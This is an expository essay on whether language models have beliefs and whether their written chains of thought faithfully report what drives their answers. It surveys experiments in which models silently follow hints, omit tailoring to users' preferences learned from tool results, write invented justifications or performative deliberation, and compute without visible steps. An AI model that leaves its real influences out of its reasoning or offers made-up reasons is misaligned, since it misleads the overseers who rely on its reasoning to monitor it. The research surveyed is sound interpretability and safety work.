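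Cappelen and Dever offer the connections as evidence of a mind. They do not claim that having a mind consists in answering questions. If we find Jones standing over a body with a knife, we suspect him of murder, even though he could conceivably be innocent. Likewise, describing a possible machine that answers questions without understanding them doesn't show that ChatGPT is such a machine.

One objection is that a model may only seem to understand us and answer our questions, as the one Guinzburg talked to did. Cappelen and Dever point out that people, especially children, make things up too, and we don't conclude that they have no minds. But some failures are better evidence against understanding than others. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.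 We would suspect that the student had memorised the answers. On the other hand, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because the word may reach them as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that everyday practice gives us some reason to credit models with undemanding states such as beliefs, though further evidence could overturn it. They advise more caution about consciousness.

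Evidence from inside the network doesn't depend on how convincing its conversation is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet the conditions that various philosophical theories set for representing something. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and often have a structure that matches what they represent. For example, researchers could read the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2, which had learned only from text.

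Goldstein and Levinstein stop short of saying that models have beliefs. On most theories, a belief represents the world and also works together with desires to guide action. A map represents a city but has no desires. Whether a chatbot meets this further condition depends on whether its writing is stable enough for us to explain it as the pursuit of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

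If models have beliefs, their sentences can express them, and the partiality and ceiling claims apply to models much as they do to people. But a model could know that Madrid is the capital of Spain and still be wrong about how it arrived at that answer. The case that models have beliefs rests mainly on how well they answer questions about the world, so it gives little reason to trust their statements about themselves.

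### Thoughts that English has no words for

A model with thoughts might have some that we can't share. Cappelen and Dever imagine that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data, and finds a factor that links certain patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The system may have discovered a disease that nobody has named yet, or the factor may fit our categories so badly that we can't work out what kind of thing it is. A system that drew maps in its own way might be even harder to understand, because its maps might not name and describe things as sentences do.

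Existing models offer a hint of this. A 2023 project used GPT-4 to describe hundreds of thousands of neurons, the individual units of a network, in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 connected one neuron with truth, skin or sun, and its descriptions fitted much of a neuron's behaviour in only a small fraction of cases. Cappelen and Dever don't treat this as proof. A neuron that responds to all three things may have several ordinary functions.

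We might still communicate with such a system by finding the closest thing we can say, as a verbal description of a painting captures part of what it shows. This would be an extreme form of the partiality claim, because the rest could not be put into English, however patient or honest the speaker was. We could also adopt a new word, such as "gloobish", for whatever makes the system's red light flash, but we would not understand what the word meant.

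If a model's thoughts were alien, it would be riskier to infer anything from the ceiling claim, because the state behind a text might contain none of the distinctions made in the text. That is unlikely to be true of everything a model writes, since predicting human text must require many of the distinctions that people draw. Cappelen and Dever themselves suggest that alien contents would exist alongside familiar ones.

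### The reasoning of a character

A model learns to write by continuing texts that people wrote, and people often explain their reasoning in those texts. So when someone asks the model to think step by step, it may produce what a person in that situation would plausibly write. On this view, the text depicts the reasoning of a character that the model simulates, and doesn't report any process in the network. In 2023, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues compared chatbots to role players.

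In a detective story, for example, the author often knows from the start who did it and chooses clues that lead the detective to the answer. The detective's reasoning may be excellent, but it is not how the author arrived at the answer. The comparison helps explain why ChatGPT claimed to be reading Guinzburg's essays, which is what a helpful editor would say. It may also explain why worked examples with faulty reasoning can improve a model's answers. The examples would show the model what sort of character to write, and the process that finds the answer would not have to follow the character's steps.

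But a character can't do arithmetic unless someone does it for him. If a detective in a novel solves a hard chess problem, the author must have solved it or copied the solution. The ceiling claim therefore still holds for the author, and likewise for a network that simulates a mathematician. A novelist can work out the problem in private before writing the scene, but when a calculation is too long for one forward pass, the network may be able to do it only through the steps the character writes down.

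Even if the character view is correct, we can't infer from it whether a particular chain of thought describes how the model got its answer. The character's steps in a long multiplication may be the network's own, but its explanation of why one essay is better than another may be made up. The view does give us a reason to be cautious about stated motives, because a statement like "I was worried that the user might be upset" describes the character's worry, and the network may have no corresponding state.

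### What an experiment can settle

Researchers can answer part of the question without deciding who is right about meaning and belief. They can test whether the network represents a particular factor or intermediate result, in the modest sense that some internal state varies with it, and whether that state affects the answer. If it does, changing the state should change the answer predictably.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known test of this kind. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the network learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

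This doesn't show that the network itself kept track of the board. Its activations might have contained only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the position. So the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when the predicted moves were illegal in the actual game. The network was therefore using the information the probe had found. Later work suggests it also relies on a collection of rules of thumb.

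The same method works on language. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the internal state that seems to mark "these" as plural and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that state to track grammatical number. Someone who thinks model outputs are meaningless can accept this result as readily as someone who thinks models have beliefs.

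Cappelen and Dever warn against reading too much into such discoveries. Suppose that whenever you thought about Aristotle, a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up. That wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina. Researchers who find an internal state that responds to pictures of dogs' snouts still need a reason to say that it represents snouts to the system, and not just to them. Changing the state supplies part of that reason, because it shows what the state does. In Othello-GPT, editing the internal state labeled as a square had the effects that changing that square would have on a real board, which is hard to explain if the label is wrong. A strict critic could still say that the network tracks patterns in lists of moves and has no idea of a board.

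A failed search proves much less than a successful one, because the network may represent a factor in a form the researchers didn't look for, or spread it over many states that they changed only one at a time.

For many practical purposes, it's enough to know that a factor affected a decision. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and writes a page about his lack of experience. Researchers find a state inside the model that varies with applicants' nationality, and when they edit that state without changing his application, the decision changes. His nationality affected the decision, and the page doesn't mention it. The researchers can establish this regardless of whether the page expresses the model's beliefs or imitates what human recruiters write. Whether the model lied to him is a further question, because a lie requires a belief and an intention to deceive.

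## What models leave out of their written reasoning

Without looking inside a model, researchers can change the nationality on a job application, see whether the model's hiring decision changes, and check whether its written reasoning mentions nationality. Such experiments have repeatedly found that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer, as we would expect from the partiality claim. How often this happens and how much it matters are harder to establish.

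### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known of these experiments comes from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, who published it in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the experiment and repeats it with more models. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
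2. They ask the same question again, but add a hint that the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they count the hint as having influenced it. If it stays with B or switches to A, they leave the case out.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought from the second run and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and a statement that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation. Another was the answer itself, placed in a block of data attached to the question as though someone had left it there by mistake.

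When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues then trained models with rewards for following wrong hints. The models came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did not encourage models to mention the hints.

The experiment assumes that the hint caused the switch, but a model that picks its words partly at random may give a different answer the second time anyway. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggests that Anthropic's correction for lucky guesses may not always work. Young reduced the problem by having each model always pick its most probable token.

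### Results for 2026

Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition can change the rate a great deal, so the rate is hard to interpret without it. Young also scored the chains with a second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and used a panel of models only for unclear cases. By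 that method Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints 98.9% of the time, compared with 68.3% by the main method. The main method assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a chain can mention a professor in passing and then argue for C without relying on the professor's opinion.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others: 79.4% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of the claims about their own earlier answers. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to deal with it, while a helpful one raises no difficulty. If so, Young's results may overstate how often models acknowledge hints, because all of the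 hints pointed to wrong answers.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Arav Dhoot ran a similar test in 2026 on 11 models, including closed commercial ones, with 60 questions that each model could usually answer correctly. The test measured how often a model followed a simple wrong hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's raw chains private, so some mentions of the hint may have been lost when the chains were summarized.

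All of these hints were part of the question, but a model working as an agent also reads emails, notes and web pages that it retrieves with software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 downloadable models would disclose that they had adapted an answer to the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's politics from a short summary or infer them from material such as emails and browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

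Among answers that agreed with the user's preference, Gema and colleagues counted how many chains of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. Every model recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between preferences that came through a tool and those that did not.

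Some of these answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence, because each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by including only questions on which the model took no firm position when it knew nothing about the user. They also excluded nearly all runs in which the chain of thought showed that the model suspected a test, though a model could suspect one without writing it down.

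### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barb's "I have to work" was true, though it left out her former husband. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that many chains of thought are similarly true but incomplete, and that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network does much of its computation in parallel, so any sequential description in words has to be selective. In their view, a chain that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the process correctly.

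They support this with two other tests. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and runs the same check. With some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed one of these tests. But passing shows only that the chain, or information the model has stored about a step in it, affects the answer. The program that added ten to every Catalan number would also pass the first test, because its answer depended on the numbers on its page even though they were wrong.

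Zaman and Srivastava also tried giving models more chances to mention the hint. They reasoned that if a chain omits the hint merely because it is selective, other chains for the same question should sometimes include it. For each question they generated 128 chains and kept those that led to the hinted answer. If n is the number they kept and c is the number of those that mention the hint, then

faithful@k = the average over all questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

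where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k chains chosen at random all omit the hint, so faithful@k is the chance that at least one of them mentions it. If 2 chains out of 10 mention the hint, for example, the chance is 20% for one chain, 53% for three and 78% for five.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma 3 model reached nearly 90% with 16 chains, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra chains made almost no difference to any of the three with two other kinds of hint. One put the answer in data attached to the question. The other marked the correct options in some worked examples with black squares, then marked the hinted option the same way. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three kinds of hint, but most with the professor's opinion.

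A score of 90% is possible even if most chains never mention the hint. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads a single chain, as people normally do, would still find no mention of it about seven times in eight.

The measure also doesn't settle whether models omit hints selectively. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't distinguish a model that always reasons from the hint but seldom mentions it from one that is only occasionally faithful. They think the flat results count against the second explanation, because random honesty should produce similar growth for every kind of hint as more chains are sampled. This argument seems weak, because growth is hard to see when the starting rate is tiny. If one chain in a thousand mentions the black squares, the chance of finding a mention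 in 16 chains is only 1.6%.

Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight length limits, but their experiment gave models more attempts rather than longer ones. Chen and colleagues had found that chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main cause. The figures are also uncertain, because the model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge found only 31% of the mentions that people found, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were correct.

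Incomplete accounts are still different from unfaithful ones, but an omission can make an account unfaithful. If a chain of thought gives four reasons for choosing C, a competent reader will assume the model chose C for those reasons. If it leaves out a fifth reason of similar weight, the account is incomplete. But if the model chose C only because of a hint, and the chain of thought leaves that out, the account is false, even if each of the four reasons is a true statement about the question.

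### How a hint can steer each step

An unmentioned hint can affect the answer in two ways. It can act on the answer directly, whatever the chain says, or it can change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separate these effects by combining questions and chains from different runs. Let p(C) be the probability that the model assigns to the hinted answer. Then

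direct effect = p(C) with the hint and the original chain − p(C) without the hint and with the original chain

indirect effect = p(C) without the hint but with the chain written under its influence − p(C) without the hint and with the original chain

and they average each over many questions. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 10% when it sees neither the hint nor the chain that the hint produced. If adding the hint alone raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If swapping in the other chain alone raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

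The professor's opinion had an indirect effect, through the chain, on all three small models' answers to every set of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. The attached data affected answers mainly directly, and the black squares mainly through the chain. Zaman and Srivastava infer that the models did not write these chains just to justify answers they had already settled on.

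A model's written reasoning can influence an answer without showing how the model reached it. A lawyer's closing speech can persuade a jury even if the lawyer took the client's side before looking at the evidence. Similarly, a model might settle on answer C at once and then write a chain of reasoning that argues for it, and the same chain would push another run towards C. To tell whether a model chose its answer before or while writing the chain, we need to know how the chain's influence builds up.

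Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured the effect of an unmentioned hint sentence by sentence. They used a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 and 40 questions on which the hint, a professor's wrong opinion, made the model noticeably more likely to give the wrong answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model only the first sentence of that chain of thought, and let it continue 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

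The more of the chain the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also didn't immediately reject the reasoning, as it might have if the reasoning had been plainly bad. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step a model chooses which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. The hint makes choices that favour the hinted answer a little more likely. For example, the word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

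A simplified calculation shows how small nudges can add up. Suppose a model makes 21 choices in its chain of reasoning, each favouring B or C, and gives the answer most of them favour. If each choice is equally likely to go either way, the model answers C half the time. If the hint raises the chance of favouring C from 50% to 60% at each choice, the model answers C about 83% of the time, though a reader who examined any one choice would find nothing odd about it.

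Macar and colleagues found something similar when a model judged job applications that differed only in the applicant's name and email address. The names, which suggested different genders and ethnic groups, affected which considerations came up in the reasoning. One common reason for rejection was that a previous job had been too senior. This can be a fair comment about an applicant's career and still appear partly because of their name.

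On this account, the chain contains real steps towards the answer but leaves out why the model took those steps and not others. Asking for more detail might not help, because a longer chain would contain more choices for the hint to influence.

### Hints that take work to decipher

A model can easily use a professor's opinion without mentioning it, because it only has to copy a letter. A hint that takes several steps to work out is harder to use silently. Dhoot tested this with hints such as "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to C.

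Models seldom followed these hints without mentioning them. Even in the worst case, Qwen3-32B, the rate was only 5 percentage points above what it would have been with no hint. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to work out the hints silently, or may have been less inclined to follow them without saying so. In a further test with more kinds of puzzle, models usually showed their working even on hints they could have solved without writing out the steps. They therefore seem to show their working partly out of habit, not only because they need to, and later training could change that habit.

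METR reached a similar result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model. It used mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve without a clue, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. METR also proposed a less demanding standard of faithfulness, under which a chain of thought passes if the model either writes that it used the clue or shows every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that the numbers came to it in a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. The chain is false about where the numbers came from, but it passes because it shows how the model got 23. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found three chains that might have failed this standard.

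METR then gave another model the problem and the chain, without the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with simple clues that the chains often failed to mention. But these conditions favoured detection, because a model that can't solve a problem and suddenly produces the right answer leaves an obvious gap in its reasoning. There is no such gap when a hint leads a model to choose one plausible option over another.

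### Computation with no written trace

These results fit the theory that long calculations have to pass through the text. One way to test how much a model can do without writing anything useful is to give it meaningless text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 leading models to answer problems immediately, with no chain of thought. In some runs they placed filler between the question and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them.

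Filler tokens can help because the network runs its layers at every token, even a meaningless one, and later positions can use the results. This lets a model do more computation in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent steps, because fixed filler can't record an intermediate result.

Many of the models became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. (Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on one task, but Baherwani and colleagues couldn't insert the filler into its replies themselves, and the figure may depend on which runs they were able to count.) The benefit was uneven, as some of their results with the numbers from 1 to 100 show:

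| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems used two four-digit numbers. Both tasks are artificial, and on such tasks filler helps much less than ordinary written reasoning does. The kind of filler also mattered, in ways that are hard to explain. Lists of animals and fruit reduced one Qwen model's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers.

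It isn't clear that models use the filler to work on the problem. A probe could predict the right answer to a code-reading task better from Qwen3-235B's activations over a list of animals than from its activations without filler, which suggests that they do. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question, filler still improved the same model's multiplication in a version of the task without worked examples. The model can't have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

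The results without filler are less open to dispute. Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 71.8% of the time when it wrote only the product, with no intermediate steps. There are 81 million such pairs, so it can hardly have memorised the answers, and whatever it did to get them took place inside the network.

### What models report about a game

Researchers can also ask a model what it thinks and compare the reply with its internal states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with three downloadable models playing three games with hidden information. In the first, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent whose strategy it had to work out. The second was a simple form of poker, and the third was The Chameleon, in which every player but one knows a secret word and everyone gives a one-word clue.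 The others try to identify the player who doesn't know the word, while that player tries to blend in.

Sobotka and colleagues asked the models about the hidden facts in plain language and trained probes to predict the same facts from the models' activations just before a move. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements. These covered the opponent's strategy, the best strategies for both players, an opponent's card in poker, and the identity of the chameleon.

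The Chameleon was an exception in which the models' statements about the secret word were more accurate than the probe. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to the probe, which they had to build differently for this task. They compared the model's activations with the list of numbers the model uses for each possible word, rather than training the probe on the right answers. A probe can therefore miss something that the model can state.

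A probe can also overstate what a network has computed, because the probe may compute the answer itself, as the Othello-GPT probe might have done. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by training an equally simple program on the information in the prompt. The program predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, since that strategy is close to a count of past moves. It did little better than chance at finding the best strategies for both players, so the network had probably done most of that computation itself.

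But the probe had an advantage over the model, because it was trained on hundreds of games labeled with the right answers. An experienced poker player may similarly see something in an opponent's face that the opponent hasn't noticed. The probe may be detecting information that the model has but can't report, or information that the model doesn't use at all.

Some evidence suggests that the models made little use of the information the probe found. When Sobotka and colleagues edited the activations to change what a model seemed to believe, its moves changed only slightly. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by acting on the beliefs the probe found. When a model ignored this information, its statement was less accurate than the probe but did not leave out anything that shaped its move.

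## When written reasoning describes something that did not happen

People sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did, and they can do this without lying. Language models do something similar. Words can therefore mislead a listener by describing thinking that didn't happen, as well as by leaving things out. Psychologists studied this problem in people first, and their dispute about when to believe what people say about their own thinking helps in judging the evidence on models.

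### Reasons that people make up

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which an interviewer asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality, and then why they had chosen it. The four pairs were identical, so a difference in quality can't explain the choices. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because they looked along the row and held off choosing until the end. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

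In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. These explanations may only have been incomplete. A student whose mother used Tide may have needed both that association and the word pair to think of it, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that their hidden causes may often have worked only in combination with others.

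Other explanations seem wrong rather than merely incomplete. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explaining their own reactions often apply a general theory about what moves people or what makes stockings good, rather than consulting any memory of what happened in their minds. An outsider could apply the same theory just as well, and the explanations are right when the theory happens to fit.

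The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. The question about the crib may have prompted students to say that it mattered, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A later series of experiments in Sweden, described in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), is more convincing. The researchers showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had turned down, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps in the first study and 27.5% in a second study with 80 people.

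On most of the other trials, people readily explained a choice they had not made. One said the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend. Johansson and colleagues compared 163 of these explanations with 228 explanations of real choices. They counted types of word and compared meanings statistically, but found very few differences. A reader with only the transcripts would have had little chance of picking out the explanations that could not be true.

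### When to trust what people say about their thinking

Three years after the stocking survey, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that psychologists were wrong to dismiss what people say about their thinking. In their view, people can reliably report information they were paying attention to if they do so while it is still in short-term memory. The best way to get such reports is to have people think aloud as they work. If people never paid attention to the information, or are asked about it too late, they have to infer an answer and may get it wrong.

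Ericsson and Simon found that people who spoke while working seldom contradicted their behaviour. In one experiment they cite, people sorting cards stated the rule they were following, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Most of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were quite different, because many of the questions came after a delay and some were about things that nobody could have remembered. A person who has taken a series of electric shocks may recall deciding to go on, but can't recall why he took more of them than the average volunteer, because he made no such comparison at the time.

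The interviewers in the stocking survey asked their question straight away, so delay was not the problem. But the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers, and no shopper had seen herself choose a different pair when the same stockings lay in a different order. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) takes this kind of defence further, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and came to prefer one, without knowing what had influenced her preference. This seems right, but she still could not answer the interviewer's question of why she chose that pair.

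Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. This is plausible for people because they are putting into words something that already has their attention. If it were also true of language models, nearly all their errors would be omissions, as the partiality claim suggests. But although a model's chain of thought looks like thinking aloud, the model may only be writing what a character who thinks aloud would say.

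### Explanations learned from people

In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave models some multiple-choice questions with worked answers, followed by a new question. In some runs, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question too, even when it was wrong. The models' written reasoning gave arguments for A based on the subject matter and didn't mention the pattern.

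Suppose a model is asked whether a sentence about football is plausible, and A stands for "implausible". If the model is following the pattern, it might choose A and write that no commentator would use such a phrase. A reader would then be wrong about why the model chose A, and might also come away with a mistaken idea about football. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but more recent models that Chen and colleagues trained to follow wrong hints also wrote false justifications for the wrong answers.

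An explanation can also be false when the answer is right. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. According to the company's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the network uses at least two paths at once. One roughly estimates the total, and another calculates the last digit exactly. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, for example, and the last digit is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, the answer must be 95.

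When someone asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding, since nobody writes down how a neural network does it. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of the shoppers. Claude gave the answer a well-informed outsider would have given, which would probably have been correct for a person who had just done the sum on paper.

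Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the network does, even for short requests, and that some of what it finds may come from the method itself. The researchers could therefore have missed a carrying step. The evidence against one is still fairly strong, because they found a different process that produces the answer. The evidence is weaker in another example, where they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute. Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, and they found no sign of one, though their method might have missed it.

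When the researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. But when it had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the network. The same model can therefore describe its working correctly on one problem and invent it on another, and both descriptions look like ordinary mathematics.

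### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also suggest that a model is still making up its mind when the answer is no longer in much doubt. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what two large downloadable models had written at each point with what one could already predict about their final answers. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Boppana and colleagues used three methods:

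1. They trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations up to that point.
2. They cut the chain off at that point and made the model answer immediately.
3. They gave the unfinished chain to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text had settled on an answer and, if so, which one.

Only the third method depends on what a reader can learn from the text. If the first two give the right prediction much earlier than the third, the answer was available inside the model before a reader could have learned it from the text.

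The results depended on the type of question. MMLU-Redux tests general and academic knowledge, and a model can answer many of its questions from memory. On this test, the probe and the early answers were accurate almost from the beginning, while Gemini needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, all three methods started not far from chance and generally improved together.

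Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how quickly the two methods' predictions improved as the chain got longer. A score near zero means that Gemini's predictions from the text improved at about the same rate as those from the other method. A high score usually means that Gemini only gradually picked up from the text something the model could have stated at the start.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Early answer compared with Gemini |
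|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, graduate science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, general knowledge | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, graduate science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" had meant. The probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability of more than 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. This pattern was common. In 215 of 522 chains on the general knowledge questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

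Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which may be too strong a word for some of these chains. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly check the alternatives before committing to it, and the checking is real even if it changes nothing. Here it did change a few answers. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on general knowledge questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the text was therefore unnecessary, and it made the outcome seem more uncertain than it was.

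Boppana and colleagues explain the pattern with Grice's maxims. Training rewards a reasoning model mainly for reaching the right answer. Relevant and well-supported steps usually help with that, so the model's written reasoning tends to stay on the subject and avoid obvious falsehoods. But the reward gives the model little reason to be brief, or to write down that it has already settled on an answer. A reader who assumes the writer is cooperating will take long deliberation as a sign that the question was hard. Boppana and colleagues admit that this explains less about cases like Turpin's, in which the stated reasons are invented.

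### Simple causes and elaborate reasons

These cases show where the ceiling claim fails. If the thought behind a text is whatever caused the answer, a text can easily be more complex than the thought. The cause of a wrong answer in Turpin's experiment was roughly that the answer had been A every time. The justification might mention commentators, the rules of football and the usual meaning of a phrase. Let C stand for the content of whatever decided the answer, and S for the written justification. In the earlier notation,

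|D(S)| > |D(C)|

because the justification draws more distinctions than the cause did. The shoppers are a similar case, since "the one on the right" is simpler than almost any opinion about stockings.

The ceiling claim compares content, and a complicated mechanism can have very simple content. A thermostat with a thousand parts may still respond only to whether the room is too cold. In the same way, a cause can be simple in content even though the network needed a complicated mechanism to detect a pattern across several examples, and a shopper's preference for the right-hand pair presumably depends on her eyesight, memory and habits.

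The claim still holds for the process that wrote the justification, as it did for the manager who turned down an applicant because of his accent. An elaborate argument for A shows that the model could build or copy one, but not that the argument led it to answer A.

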